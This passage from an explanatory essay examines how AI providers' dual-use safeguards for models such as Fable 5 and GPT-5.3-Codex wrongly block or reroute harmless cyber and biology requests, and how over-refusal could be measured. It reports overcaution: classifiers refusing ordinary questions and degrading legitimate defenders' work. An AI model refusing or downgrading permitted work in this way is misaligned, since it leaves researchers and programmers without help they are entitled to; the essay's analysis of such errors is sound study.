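Fallback resolves part of the disagreement, because a defender loses little on tasks that Opus can do about as well as Fable. The serious conflict is over difficult defensive work, such as finding complex vulnerabilities or developing drugs, where Opus can't match Fable and the defender loses the same capability that makes Fable dangerous if misused. Moving the threshold can't settle this conflict, because an attacker and a defender may send the same request. The provider needs to know more about who is asking, so vetted access is the best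 remedy for these users. The slow opening of the vetted-access programmes is therefore a serious problem, since a biologist who needed Fable 5 for research in June was still waiting in September.

Anthropic partly accepted the defenders' argument when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. In July, it had already agreed with the security community that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The case for caution was weaker for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI was unsure whether the model had dangerous capabilities, while the programmers it wrongly rerouted certainly got a worse product.

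### Counting complaints

Anthropic acknowledges that many users have called Fable 5's safeguards "overly broad", but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of wrong blocks. Two hundred complaints could mean that users reported half of 400 wrong blocks, or one in a thousand of 200,000. People complain more when they notice a block, so adding notices can increase complaints even if wrong blocks become rarer. The *Ask HN* user noticed the switch to GPT-5.2 because Codex slowed down, but others may have blamed a bad day or their own instructions.

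Complaints are much better at revealing kinds of error. A developer that had tested its cyber classifier only on obvious attacks and ordinary conversation might never have thought to test cookie handling. The most useful complaints include the exact request, because other people can then repeat it. Anyone could type "What is protein?" and see which model answered. The problem disappeared a day or so later, but that showed only that Fable 5 could now answer this question. To find out whether Anthropic had fixed more than that one question, a tester would need to try a hundred similar questions from a school textbook.

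To measure how often members of a profession are wrongly blocked, researchers need a record of both their blocked requests and the ones that went through. Researchers could recruit biologists and security professionals, log all their requests for a month with their consent, and have independent experts judge the blocked ones. The study would include people who never complain, and it could report separate rates for virologists and for doctors who ask about blood tests. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex are not broken down by profession.

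Tests with prepared questions, such as SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, come closer to measuring how often harmless requests are refused, because they count refusals among a known number of such requests. But SecureBio chose the requests, and its comparison doesn't measure how often working biologists send similar ones.
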